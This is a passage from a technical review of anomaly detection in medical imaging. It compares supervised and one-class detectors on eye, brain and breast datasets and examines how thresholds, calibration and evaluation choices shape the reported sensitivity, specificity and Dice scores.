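DRA had the highest AUROC on four of the five test sets. PatchCore ranked second overall and had the highest AUROC on the fifth, JSIEC. DRA also did better than the other methods on individual seen diseases, but PatchCore did better on some unseen ones, such as macular holes and optic disc swelling.

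PatchCore's win on JSIEC needs qualifying because two of the unseen "abnormal" categories are blurred photographs, and DRA did worse than every other method on one of them. A one-class detector should give a blurred photograph a high score, since it differs from a normal one, but detecting blur is a check on image quality rather than a diagnosis.

### Sensitivity and specificity at the reported thresholds

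The two best detectors have fairly similar AUROCs but very different sensitivity and specificity. Each cell below gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent. Sensitivity is calculated over all abnormal photographs together on RIADD and averaged over diseases on the other sets.

| Detector | RIADD | JSIEC | OCT 2017 | OCTDL | OCTID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRA (supervised) | 68.3 / 90.3 | 80.0 / 94.7 | 100.0 / 98.4 | 98.9 / 15.1 | 97.1 / 95.1 |
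| PatchCore (one-class) | 94.9 / 13.6 | 99.5 / 21.1 | 99.6 / 81.6 | 96.2 / 45.2 | 89.8 / 95.1 |
| SimpleNet (one-class) | 99.8 / 0.9 | 99.9 / 13.2 | 98.8 / 75.2 | 75.5 / 83.4 | 96.3 / 28.2 |
| EDC (one-class) | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 22.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| DDAD-ASR (semi-supervised) | 24.1 / 88.6 | 91.9 / 47.4 | 99.5 / 6.4 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| SoftPatch (fully unsupervised) | 97.7 / 5.8 | 99.3 / 10.5 | 99.3 / 34.0 | 96.5 / 33.7 | 96.4 / 72.8 |

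Suppose an eye clinic photographs 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease, and the detectors perform as they did on RIADD. DRA would find 68 of the 100 and flag 87 healthy people, so 44% of its flags would be correct. PatchCore would find 95 and flag 778 healthy people, so 11% of its flags would be correct. A PatchCore flag would therefore raise the probability that a patient is ill only from 10% to 11%.

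Being cleared by PatchCore is no stronger evidence of health than being cleared by DRA. PatchCore would clear 127 people, about one in 25 of them ill, and DRA would clear 844, about one in 27 of them ill. The clinic could match PatchCore's result by using DRA and then sending a random 85% of the people DRA cleared to the doctor anyway, which would raise the same number of false alarms and find 95 of the 100 ill people. PatchCore's high sensitivity on RIADD therefore comes almost entirely from a threshold so low that it flags nearly everyone.

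EDC flagged every photograph in RIADD, yet its F1 score was 0.830, higher than DRA's 0.793, because 71% of the photographs in that set are abnormal and so most of its flags were correct. At that threshold, EDC would be useless in a clinic where most patients are healthy.

DRA had the opposite problem on the OCT scans. On OCT 2017, the collection it had trained on, its specificity was 98.4%, so it would flag about 14 of 900 healthy patients. On OCTDL its specificity was 15.1%, so it would flag 764 of them. Its sensitivity was about 99% or better on both, so it would miss few ill patients, but with its OCTDL specificity doctors would still have to look at nearly every scan. On OCTID its specificity was 95.1%, which a clinic could accept.

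DRA still had the highest AUROC of the six detectors on OCTDL. It ranked the scans well, but its threshold was wrong for them. The new scanner in the earlier example caused the same failure by shifting every score without changing their order.

Detectors trained only on healthy images also performed inconsistently across datasets. PatchCore's specificity fell from 81.6% on OCT 2017 to 45.2% on OCTDL, a large drop though smaller than DRA's, but was 95.1% on OCTID. SimpleNet did well on OCTDL, where DRA failed, and badly on OCTID, where DRA did well. A hospital could not have predicted from the OCT 2017 results whether any of these detectors would do well or badly on other images.

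### Seen and unseen diseases

Results on RIADD differ greatly between diseases, which the averages do not show. The table gives DRA's sensitivity for 12 of the dataset's 15 conditions, all at a specificity of 90.3%. The numbers of photographs and the figure for branch vein occlusion were calculated from the published percentages.

| Condition | In the training images? | Photographs | Flagged by DRA |
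|---|---|---|---|
| Severe short-sightedness | Yes | 75 | 97.3% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Yes | 401 | 95.0% |
| Macular degeneration | Yes | 69 | 92.8% |
| Drusen (fatty deposits) | Yes | 152 | 73.0% |
| Optic disc cupping (a sign of glaucoma) | Yes | 155 | 48.4% |
| Central retinal vein occlusion | No | 42 | 95.2% |
| Branch retinal vein occlusion | No | 82 | 89.0% |
| Changes in the pigment layer | No | 23 | 60.9% |
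| Pale optic disc | No | 44 | 45.5% |
| Fluid under the central retina | No | 54 | 42.6% |
| Swollen optic disc | No | 81 | 40.7% |
| Macular hole | No | 315 | 32.7% |

Over all 15 conditions, DRA flagged 83% of the photographs of seen diseases and 53% of the photographs of unseen diseases. With this software, a diabetic screening service would miss one in 20 cases of retinopathy, while a general eye clinic would miss two in three macular holes, which blur central vision and often need surgery. Macular holes account for about 40% of the cases DRA missed on this set.

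How a disease looks seems to affect detection at least as much as whether the training images included labelled cases of it. DRA detected both kinds of blocked vein, which were not in its training set, about as well as diabetic retinopathy, which was. Blocked veins and advanced diabetic retinopathy both cause bleeding into the retina, so training on labelled cases of retinopathy probably helped DRA detect blocked veins too. It detected fewer than half of the cupped optic discs, although its training set included glaucoma. Cupping is a slight change in the shape of the disc, and the training photographs were labelled with a diagnosis of glaucoma, which doctors do not base on cupping alone.

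The OCT results support that reading. On OCTID, DRA found 98.0% of macular holes and 96.1% of cases of fluid under the central retina, at a specificity of 95.1%, although it had trained on neither condition. A macular hole appears as a small dark spot in a photograph but as a gap in the layers of the retina in an OCT cross-section, and the three diseases in the OCT training set all distort those layers too.

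PatchCore did not depend on seen diseases in this way. It flagged about 92% of the seen cases on RIADD and 98% of the unseen ones. But at this threshold it also flagged 86.4% of healthy photographs, about the same as its rate for drusen (86.8%) and higher than its rate for optic disc cupping (82.6%). It was useful for ruling out macular holes, since it flagged 99.4% of them and a patient it did not flag was very unlikely to have one.

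### How far to trust this comparison

Unlike an ordinary classifier, DRA is designed to detect diseases missing from the labelled cases. It also trains on artificially altered images and compares each image with healthy ones. Lian and colleagues did not test a plain classifier, which most commercial products probably contain, so it is unclear whether one would do worse than 32.7% on macular holes.

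The comparison includes three one-class methods but only one method for each other kind of training, so the difference between DRA and DDAD-ASR may reflect their designs more than the difference between supervised and semi-supervised training. SoftPatch was also at a disadvantage because it needs mostly healthy training cases, and 41% of the training photographs and 68% of the training OCT scans were diseased. Its poor specificity on OCT 2017 is roughly what one would expect from a detector that had learned to treat common eye diseases as normal.

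The one-class detectors, however, had some help from diseased images, which a strict one-class detector would not get. The team chose each method's learning rate, training time and final version by its performance on a small validation set, in which half the photographs and three quarters of the OCT scans were diseased. The diseased images showed only seen diseases, so the choice may have favoured versions that suit those diseases.

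The choice of thresholds is a bigger difficulty. Lian and colleagues do not explain how they set them. They can't have tuned them for the best F1 on RIADD, since flagging every photograph would have beaten the F1 of both DRA and PatchCore. The thresholds give the six detectors very different balances of sensitivity and specificity, so a direct reading of the table is unfair to PatchCore. At a specificity of 90%, PatchCore would have a much lower sensitivity than 94.9%, but the published table doesn't show how much lower. The AUROC compares the detectors themselves more fairly, while the table better shows how they would perform in a hospital that used these thresholds.

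JSIEC also has only 38 normal photographs. DRA classified 36 of them correctly, a specificity of 94.7%, but the true specificity could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

The benchmark used a fixed and very large number of labels, so DRA's lead is weak evidence of how it would perform in a hospital with a dozen cases of a rare eye disease. Detectors that use no labels did best when labels were that scarce in the factory simulations of Wheat and colleagues. Lian and colleagues also propose a detector, described in a later section, that combines DRA with a memory of healthy features.

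### Benchmarks with no supervised detector

Two larger benchmarks cover more parts of the body, but both test only detectors trained on healthy images, so they can't show how supervised and one-class detectors compare. Cai and colleagues ran 30 methods on seven datasets. In *BMAD*, Bao, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran 15 on six datasets: brain MRI, liver CT, two sets of retinal OCT scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes.

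These benchmarks are useful for choosing among one-class detectors. In both, methods that use a network pretrained on ordinary photographs generally did best. Bao and colleagues reported a highest AUROC of 0.986 on OCT 2017, 0.917 on brain tumours, 0.832 on chest X-rays, 0.775 on lymph nodes and 0.723 on the liver. This spread suggests that one-class detection is nearly solved for some tasks and close to useless for others. The liver figure may be too low, because the healthy training scans came from one collection and all the test scans from another, so even healthy test scans may have looked abnormal.

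The two benchmarks also show how much the result depends on the people running the test. Cai and colleagues took their lymph-node images from *BMAD*. They trained on the same number of normal images, 5,088, and their test set has exactly as many images as *BMAD*'s test and validation sets together. Five methods appear in both papers:

| Method | AUROC, Bao and colleagues | AUROC, Cai and colleagues |
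|---|---|---|
| CutPaste | 0.752 | 0.413 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.695 | 0.425 |
| Reverse distillation | 0.668 | 0.595 |
| CFA | 0.656 | 0.542 |
| GANomaly | 0.544 | 0.502 |

Every method did worse in the second test, and CutPaste went from the best of the five to the worst. Cai and colleagues also tried two other versions of CutPaste, and the better one reached 0.568. One difference is that Bao and colleagues chose the final version of each detector using validation images that included cancer, while Cai and colleagues had no validation set. The networks and their starting weights probably differed too. Whatever the cause, the two teams' figures for one method differ as much as the figures for a good method and a bad one.

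The teams also disagree about methods that compare an image's features with those of a reference. Cai and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable for medical images, while Bao and colleagues rank PatchCore and reverse distillation among their three best. They disagree mostly because they tested different sets of methods. Cai's team based its conclusion on CFA and one other method, and CFA also did badly on several of the datasets Bao's team used. Cai's team did not test PatchCore, which was the best one-class detector in the eye benchmark, so its conclusion is probably too broad.

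A published baseline can also be far too weak. On OCT 2017, an earlier paper reported an AUROC of 0.830 for a plain autoencoder, which made newer methods look impressive at 0.94 to 0.98. Cai and colleagues' own plain autoencoder reached 0.964. Lian and colleagues found that scores on OCT 2017 are close to their ceiling, so a high score there is weak evidence for a new method.

Neither benchmark puts much weight on thresholds. Cai and colleagues use only threshold-free measures or the best possible Dice, because they consider choosing a threshold an unsolved problem. Bao and colleagues rely mainly on the AUROC, both for whole images and for pixels. The pixel AUROC can be very misleading. On the liver scans, PaDiM had a pixel AUROC of 0.909 but an image AUROC of 0.508, which is about chance level. The pixel score is high because most of each image is black background, and a detector gets credit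 for leaving it unmarked.

Without a supervised detector in the same test, the reader can't tell whether an AUROC of 0.83 on chest X-rays is close to the best possible for those images or far below it. The score also depends on the images chosen. Cai and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.911 on a set of chest X-rays where the only disease was clouding of the lung. Their best detector reached 0.769 on another set with 14 kinds of abnormality, which is closer to what a general hospital sees.

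### Breast MRI, with a plain classifier

*Cancer Detection in Breast MRI Screening via Explainable AI Anomaly Detection* (Oviedo, Kazerouni and colleagues, 2025) included a plain classifier. The study used 9,567 examinations of 5,026 women at one American centre. A program flattened each three-dimensional scan into one image per breast. The outcome was whether a biopsy found cancer around the time of the scan or in the following year.

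Their anomaly detector, FCDD, gives each region of the image a score. Training pushes the average score towards zero for cancer-free breasts and away from zero for breasts with cancer. The researchers trained the plain classifier on the same images and labels to output a probability of cancer. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four.

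| Test | Share with cancer | AUROC, FCDD | AUROC, plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breasts, cross-validation | 20.0% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| No known cancer, cross-validation | 1.85% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Later patients, all breasts | 23.7% | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Later patients, no known cancer | 12.6% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Other hospitals | 50% | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Oviedo and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection is better than ordinary classification. In the terms used here, however, both detectors are supervised, since FCDD also learned from labelled cancers. The study shows that a detector that models normal breasts can make slightly better use of the same labels than one that only separates two groups. It doesn't show how well a detector would perform without labelled cancers.

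The gain is small in screening, where it matters most. In the second row, which resembles screening, the difference of 0.03 is as large as the standard deviation between training runs. With both detectors set to find 97% of cancers, specificity was 13% for FCDD and 9% for the plain classifier. Of 1,000 breasts, FCDD would clear about 128 healthy ones and the classifier about 88, and each would miss about one cancer per 1,800 breasts. Clearing 40 more breasts per thousand would be some help to a busy department, but radiologists would still have to read about 87% of the images.

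The statistical tests make the difference look more certain than it is. Most of the published p-values for cross-validation are below 0.001, but the test the researchers used can't give a value below 0.06 with five pairs of results. They presumably counted all 25 training runs, five per group of patients, as separate evidence, even though runs on the same group share patients and cancers.

The results from other hospitals are more relevant to robustness. Without further training, the plain classifier scored 0.79 and FCDD 0.86. The classifier was also much worse at marking abnormal areas, with a pixel AUROC against expert outlines of 0.55, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.85 for FCDD. But the researchers' software could process only 221 of the 385 external examinations, so these figures describe only the scans that caused no technical trouble. All 221 women had cancer, and the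 "healthy" images appear to be of their other breasts. Women who come for screening could differ from them.

### Outlining lesions

Labels seem to help more when the detector has to outline a lesion than when it has to flag an image. *MedSAD-CLIP* compares detectors with different amounts of labelled disease on the same four sets of images: brain tumours on MRI, retinal swelling on OCT, COVID-19 on lung CT and breast tumours on ultrasound. Most of them adapt CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with written descriptions. A zero-shot detector has no training images from the dataset being tested, and a few-shot detector has a handful.

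| Dice | Brain | Retina | Lung | Breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three zero-shot detectors | 0.435 | 0.480 | 0.217 | 0.415 |
| MVFA, few-shot | 0.483 | 0.669 | 0.685 | 0.521 |
| MVFA, all labels | 0.647 | 0.912 | 0.732 | 0.766 |
| nnU-Net, all labels | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.895 | 0.546 |
| MedSAD-CLIP, all labels | 0.895 | 0.932 | 0.872 | 0.850 |
| Training images | 3,715 | 1,805 | 894 | 486 |
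| Test images | 83 | 115 | 383 | 161 |

The two MVFA rows give the most direct comparison because they differ only in the number of labels. Full labels raised the Dice score by 0.16 on the brain, 0.24 on the retina, 0.05 on the lung and 0.24 on the breast. The gain in classifying whole images could be much smaller. Another detector, BGAD, classified 90.4% of the brain images correctly with a few labels and 95.2% with all of them, while its Dice score rose from 0.357 to 0.689.

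The row for nnU-Net, a standard network for outlining organs and lesions, shows that labels don't guarantee a good result. On breast ultrasound, where tumours fade gradually into the surrounding tissue, nnU-Net trained on 486 images did barely better than MVFA trained on a few.

The last detector's lead deserves less weight than the general pattern. It comes from a table in the paper that introduced the detector, and Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee remark that such papers usually include a table in which the new method ranks first. The brain test is also tiny, and its 83 slices may come from only a few patients, since each brain yields many slices. The 3,715 training and 83 test images match the sizes of the test and validation sets in *BMAD*, and the retina figures match in the same way. The team therefore seems to have trained on *BMAD*'s test set, which contains labelled disease, and tested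 on its small validation set.

None of the detectors in this comparison were trained on healthy images alone, so the one-class figure has to come from another paper. The closest match is the best Dice that Cai and colleagues obtained for brain tumours, 0.711, with the denoising autoencoder. Both papers used slices from the same public collection of FLAIR scans, though not the same slices. nnU-Net's Dice of 0.859 is about 0.15 higher. The gap may well be larger in practice, because the 0.711 was calculated with the best possible threshold for the test images. The two papers may also have averaged Dice differently, so the second decimal place means little.

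Other recent brain studies report similar results. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, tested one-class detectors on scans from many centres and found Dice scores from about 0.03 to 0.65, depending on the method, the type of lesion and the type of scan. Training on more healthy scans improved results only modestly. *Towards Label-Free Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) describes a detector that was trained only on healthy scans and detected 89.4% of tumours. Most of the tumours it missed appeared dark on contrast-enhanced scans. Its developers accept that it still performs worse than the best supervised methods, and their software keeps only one marked region per scan, so it can't outline a second tumour.

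These brain comparisons favour supervised networks by testing them on the same type of lesion they trained on. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review, warns that networks such as nnU-Net lead on curated benchmarks but may perform worse on diseases they have not seen. In the eye benchmark, detection fell from 83% of seen cases to 53% of unseen ones. A brain network trained on tumours could lose as much or more on strokes, abscesses and bleeding, and the 0.15 gap in Dice on tumours does not show how the methods would compare on those lesions.

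## Setting a threshold that still holds on new patients

Many of the Dice scores in the brain comparisons used the threshold that gave the best result on the test images. A hospital can't choose its threshold that way because it has to set one before it sees new patients. The method it uses instead determines how many healthy people the detector flags, and whether an unsupervised detector still needs labelled examples of disease.

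### Three sources for a threshold

A developer can set the threshold from healthy cases alone. They score healthy scans that the detector did not train on, decide what share of these scans they can tolerate as false alarms, and set the threshold so that this share scores above it. A detector usually gives its own training scans lower scores, so using those would make the threshold too low. Frotscher and colleagues describe a preset false-positive limit as the practice in classical anomaly detection. The limit controls specificity, and sensitivity then depends on the detector.

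Alternatively, the developer can try many thresholds on validation cases that include labelled disease, and keep the threshold with the best Youden index, F1 or Dice. These cases are kept apart from the training and test data. Frotscher and colleagues did this for their brain benchmark, using scans with several types of lesion.

A threshold chosen on validation data may not carry over to test data, even within one dataset. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification*, a 2026 study of CT slices, tested two versions of a classifier at five image settings. The default threshold of 0.5 was useless, and one version flagged none of the 242 slices with lesions at any of the settings. The researchers then chose thresholds that kept sensitivity at 90% or more on validation slices. On the test slices, sensitivity was at least 97.9%, but specificity was between 4.9% and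 37.4% for one version and about 1% for the other.

Finally, some researchers choose the threshold that scores best on the test set itself, which overstates the performance a hospital would get. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) recommends the threshold with the highest F1 as a fair way to compare methods, since each one then appears at its best. Part of the overstatement comes from chance. Suppose a detector assigns scores at random and the test has 20 ill and 20 healthy people. Its true Youden index is 0 at every threshold, yet the best threshold for those 40 people gives an index of 0.17 on average, for example a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 58%. With 1,000 people in each group, the average falls to 0.03.

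Even with a large test set, tuning on test cases tells the developer what the disease looks like. In *IterMask3D*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared their own brain anomaly detector with a denoising autoencoder. The autoencoder's Dice on tumours in FLAIR scans was 0.366 when they trained it with noise of the usual strength. It rose to 0.667 with the strength that worked best on the test scans, close to their own method's 0.697. They did this tuning openly, to give the competing method its best chance. The improvement is too large to be luck, and probably came from stronger noise resembling bright tumours better. But a team with only healthy scans would have had no reason to prefer the stronger noise.

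### Labels of disease in "unsupervised" results

Besides the threshold, a developer must choose when to stop training, because a neural network passes over its training data many times and its scores change with each pass. *Feasibility of Universal Anomaly Detection without Knowing the Abnormality in Medical Images* pointed out in 2023 that many developers of detectors trained only on healthy images stop at the pass that best separates healthy from diseased validation images. The detector then depends partly on examples of a disease that is supposed to be unknown.

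The researchers measured how much this matters with seven versions of five detectors, on four sets of medical images and two of everyday objects. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the seven versions.

| Detector | Fixed number of passes | Chosen on healthy images | Chosen separately for each test image | Chosen on healthy and diseased images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipGANomaly (rebuilds the image) | 0.648 | 0.669 | 0.804 | 0.875 |
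| Plain autoencoder, large images | 0.446 | 0.471 | 0.516 | 0.583 |
| IGD (models the density of compressed images) | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| PANDA (distance between pretrained features) | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.935 | 0.944 |

SkipGANomaly looks nearly as good as IGD when diseased images are used to make the choice, but far worse when only healthy images are used. PANDA hardly needs the diseased images, probably because its network had already learned useful features from ordinary photographs.

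The fourth column shows a way to recover part of the loss without labels. The software saves copies of the network from different stages of training. For each test image, it divides the score from each copy by that copy's average score on healthy images and keeps the largest ratio. This takes more storage and several times the computation.

Image size mattered more than the stopping point. One autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.904 for Crohn's disease in bowel tissue with images of 64 by 64 pixels, but 0.020 with images of 256 by 256. For metastatic breast cancer, the AUROC was 0.658 with the smaller images and 0.962 with the larger ones. A developer with only healthy images can't tell which size to use.

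The one-class results of Han and colleagues, Lian and colleagues, and Bao and colleagues all depend on labels in this way, which also makes comparing them with supervised detectors less meaningful. For example, the brain dataset in the 2023 study had 600 labelled tumour images for validation, and a team could have trained a supervised detector on them.

### How much the evaluation decides

In *MIRTO* (October 2026), Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee measured how far the ranking of detectors depends on such choices. They scored the four one-class detectors on the 312 tumour patients in 15,552 defensible ways. These combined three rules for setting the threshold, four limits on the volume of wrongly marked tissue, three ways of tidying the marked area, three definitions of a lesion, four rules for counting a lesion as found, three ways of averaging over patients, two choices of brain region and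 six measures.

They then calculated that the choice of detector accounted for 95% of the variation in AUROC over voxels (three-dimensional pixels), 77% of the variation in Dice, and only 14% of the variation in lesion sensitivity. The AUROC figure is high partly because most of the choices they varied, such as the threshold, can't affect AUROC. The Dice figure is high mainly because AnomalyDINO was far behind the other detectors. Each of the three detectors that rebuild the scan ranked first in 26% to 39% of the Dice evaluations.

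Lesion sensitivity depends mostly on what counts as a lesion. The expert outlines contain 5,473 pieces, of which 472 are at least 50 cubic millimetres. One detector, REFLECT, found 287 lesions, which is 61% of the larger pieces or 5% of all of them. Neither percentage shows how sensitivity varies with lesion size, which matters to patients. The three reconstruction-based detectors each found at least 91% of large lesions but no more than 12 of the 165 lesions under about 17 cubic centimetres.

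Thresholds also explain why one detector appeared to beat another. For UCCD and cDDPM, both diffusion models, the researchers set each threshold on 24 other tumour patients, allowing an average of 20 cubic centimetres of wrongly marked tissue. On the test patients, UCCD had a Dice of 0.539 and cDDPM 0.519, a statistically significant difference. But UCCD's threshold was laxer on these patients, and it wrongly marked 18.9 cubic centimetres on average, compared with 12.9 for cDDPM. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that both marked the same volume, the difference in Dice was −0.001.

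Limiting the average volume wrongly marked also does little to protect individual patients. Depending on the detector, 16% to 30% of patients had more than 20 cubic centimetres wrongly marked, and the worst case had 604. Setting these thresholds required expert outlines of the 24 patients' tumours, so even this protocol used labelled disease.

The largest error came from misreading the layout of the files. Each detector stores its maps differently, and the researchers at first read cDDPM's maps with the axes in the wrong order and ignored how the software had cropped them. This gave a voxel AUROC of 0.583, compared with 0.873 when the maps were read correctly. The AUROC for deciding which slices contain tumour changed much less, by 0.112, because a slice with a tumour still has one after its rows and columns are swapped. It is also a weak measure because tumours tend to appear in the large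 slices near the middle of the brain. Ranking slices by the amount of brain they contain gave an AUROC of 0.884, against 0.887 to 0.907 for the three rebuilding detectors.

Counting the patients whose voxel AUROC is below 0.5 can catch this kind of mistake. With the axes swapped, 24% of patients fell below that level, a share high enough to suggest misaligned files rather than a poor detector.

The evidence comes from one collection of large tumours on one type of scan, and the researchers developed and tested the protocol on the same 312 patients. The shares may differ in other data, but the arithmetic behind the lesion counts and the threshold effect applies to any detector.

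### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a mathematical guarantee that limits false alarms. Suppose a hospital has 99 healthy scans that the detector did not train on, and will accept false alarms in 5% of healthy people. It runs the detector on those scans, takes the 95th smallest score as the threshold, and flags every new patient who scores above it.

The 99 healthy patients' scores divide the line of possible scores into 100 intervals, including the one below the smallest score and the one above the largest. If the next healthy patient comes from the same population, their score is equally likely to fall in any of these intervals. Five intervals lie above the 95th smallest score, so setting the threshold at that score gives a 5 in 100 chance of a false alarm.

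With n healthy scans and a false-alarm limit α, the threshold is the kth smallest of their scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. A 5% limit needs at least 19 healthy scans and a 1% limit at least 99. The rule works for any detector, good or bad. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) contrasts it with ordinary thresholds, whose false-alarm rate is typically unclear until the system is in use.

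The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 scans that the hospital might have collected. Its own set may have unusually low scores, which would push the false-alarm rate above 5%. The true rate lies between about 1.7% and 10% for 95% of possible sets, and it exceeds 5% for 44% of them. The hospital could cut the chance of exceeding 5% to about 4% by using the 98th smallest score as the threshold. The average false-alarm rate would then be 2%, but the detector would miss more disease.

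*MIRTO* tested the method with a different limit, allowing no more than 10% of patients to have over 20 cubic centimetres of wrongly marked tissue. With thresholds calibrated on the 24 patients, 3% to 10% of test patients exceeded that volume, compared with 16% to 30% before. Dice fell by 0.05 to 0.12. Of 1,000 random calibration sets of 24 patients, about three in ten produced thresholds that missed the 10% target, as the theory predicts.

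The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the calibration patients. The scanner in the earlier example, which raised every score by 0.5, would increase the false-alarm rate from 5% to 12.6%. The rate can also differ between groups even when the overall rate is 5%. For example, if a fifth of healthy patients are old, a detector that flags 20% of them and 1.25% of the healthy younger patients has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

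The guarantee also does not cover sensitivity. A detector that scores people at random meets the 5% limit on false alarms but finds only 5% of ill people. In the earlier example with 100 measurements, both detectors raised false alarms in 5% of healthy people, but the supervised detector found 91% of ill people and the one-class detector found 16%.

Guaranteeing a miss rate requires labelled cases of disease. If a hospital has 99 diseased scans and sets the threshold at their fifth-lowest score, the detector will miss on average 5% of new diseased patients, provided they have the same mix of diseases. If this threshold is below the one from the healthy scans, no single threshold meets the limits on both misses and false alarms. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) describes PAC-Wrap, an existing method that uses some labels to bound both kinds of error.

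A limit on the false-alarm rate can still leave precision low. In the screening example with 60 ill people among 10,000, a 5% limit allows 497 false alarms, and with that many, at most 11% of flags are correct. *Beyond Validity* (2026) discusses a way to limit the share of flags that are false. To calculate each patient's p-value, the software counts the calibration scores at least as high as the patient's, adds one, and divides by n + 1, where n is the number of calibration scores. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the patients from lowest p-value to highest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k/m times the chosen limit, where m is the number of patients. The procedure flags the k patients with the lowest p-values.

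This takes many more healthy scans. To flag 60 people out of 10,000 with a 10% limit on false flags, their p-values must be 0.0006 or lower, which requires at least 1,666 healthy calibration scans. With 99 scans, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, and the procedure would flag nobody unless at least 1,000 patients scored higher than all 99.

### A threshold for each patient

Some detectors set a separate threshold for each patient. Liang and colleagues' software hides the whole brain, rebuilds it, and uncovers the tissue it rebuilt accurately, so the hidden area shrinks towards the lesion. To decide when to stop, it shrinks the area in steps of 1% of the brain's volume and records the error threshold each step requires. This threshold rises slowly over healthy tissue and steeply at the lesion. The software fits the curve a·tan(bt) to these thresholds, where t is the number of steps, and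 stops where the slope first passes a preset value.

Compared with using one threshold per scan type, this raised Dice on two-dimensional slices from 0.617 to 0.643 for contrast-enhanced scans and by 0.011 or less for three other types. The main benefit is that it needs no validation scans. But the slope still has to be chosen in advance, and the team used a different value for three-dimensional tumour scans to get more accurate outlines. To flag whole scans, they use the size of the final area as the score, which needs its own threshold. They also warn that the software may treat a subtle lesion as normal and uncover it if the errors there are no larger than those caused by a different scanner.

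A patient who wears a monitor for days can supply the healthy data for setting their own threshold. Jeppesen, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, detected seizures from changes in heart rhythm. They set each patient's threshold at 105% of the highest score in the first 24 hours, excluding seizures. In 17 patients whose heart rate rose sharply during seizures, the device detected 38 of 42 seizures, with an average of 2.5 false alarms a day.

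By the same counting argument, if a patient's seizure-free days are alike, a one-day baseline leaves a 50% chance that the next day has a higher peak. The 5% margin reduces that chance only somewhat, and the median patient had 1.1 false alarms a day. Without a margin, it would take 19 days of baseline to reduce the chance to one in 20.

The baseline also has to include the kinds of activity the patient will do later. Four recordings produced 65 of the 90 false alarms, and two of those patients had skipped the exercise test on the first day. Without those two patients, the average fell to 1.66 false alarms a day, still above the 1.43 that the meta-analysis *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* reports for convulsive seizures. In earlier studies, Jeppesen and colleagues let the detector keep adapting to each patient, which cut false alarms to 0.22 a day but also lowered sensitivity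 to 71.4%.

### Resetting the threshold at each hospital

A threshold from one hospital can fail at another even when the scanners are similar. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* tested one system on four sets of patients scanned on the same make of machine. The researchers chose a threshold on each set that gave a sensitivity of at least 90%, then applied it to the others. Sensitivity ranged from 74% to 97% and specificity from 37% to 76%. The problem was more severe for DRA, a supervised detector whose specificity fell from 98.4% to 15.1% on another set of OCT eye scans.

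A hospital can reset the threshold without knowing any diagnoses, by tracking how many people the software flags. The British breast-screening researchers did this in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They had set thresholds for two screening services using mammograms about eight years old. After two weeks of live use, the software was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the radiologists who read the mammograms first recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers reset the thresholds, aiming for the software to flag at most two percentage points more women than the radiologists recalled. It then flagged 6.7% at one service, which met the target, but 10.0% at the other, where the radiologists recalled 4.7%. The researchers couldn't check sensitivity closely, because screening found only 73 cancers among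 the 9,266 women in the live test.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of reset in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. Their method adjusts the scores from a new scanner to match the distribution of scores from the old one. With a single threshold, this amounts to flagging the same share of cases as before.

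Setting the threshold to flag the same share of patients at a new hospital works only if the share of ill people stays the same. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% flags 18% of patients at a hospital where 10% are ill. If 40% of patients at a second hospital are ill and the detector also flags 18% there, it can find at most 45% of the ill patients, even if every flag is correct. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) reports this effect in software that finds dividing cells on microscope slides. On a new scanner, the method raised one model's F1 from 0.725 to 0.760. When the researchers changed the mix so that 20% of the cells were dividing, compared with 32% to 45% on the original scanners, the method lowered F1 from 0.609 to 0.566.

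Setting the threshold on labelled local cases avoids that assumption but can't fix a detector that ranks cases badly. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five networks on each of three collections of retinal photographs and tested them on the other two. The average AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.702. They then reset each threshold to maximise the Youden index on a labelled tenth of the new images (48 to 70 photographs).

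| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, on the collection used for training | 83.1% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Original, on new collections | 72.6% | 50.6% | 61.6% |
| Reset on a tenth of the new images | 60.9% | 67.0% | 63.9% |

Resetting the threshold mostly traded sensitivity for specificity, raising the share of glaucoma the networks missed from 27% to 39%. A screening service would probably prefer the original threshold. It could also have reset the threshold for a chosen sensitivity instead of the best Youden index, but two of the three collections supplied only about 17 glaucoma photographs for the reset, too few to set a high sensitivity reliably.

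Local scans of healthy patients are much easier to collect than local scans showing disease. With 99 healthy scans, a hospital can use conformal calibration to restore a 5% false-alarm rate, however its scanner affects the scores. It still needs local cases of disease to measure the remaining sensitivity.

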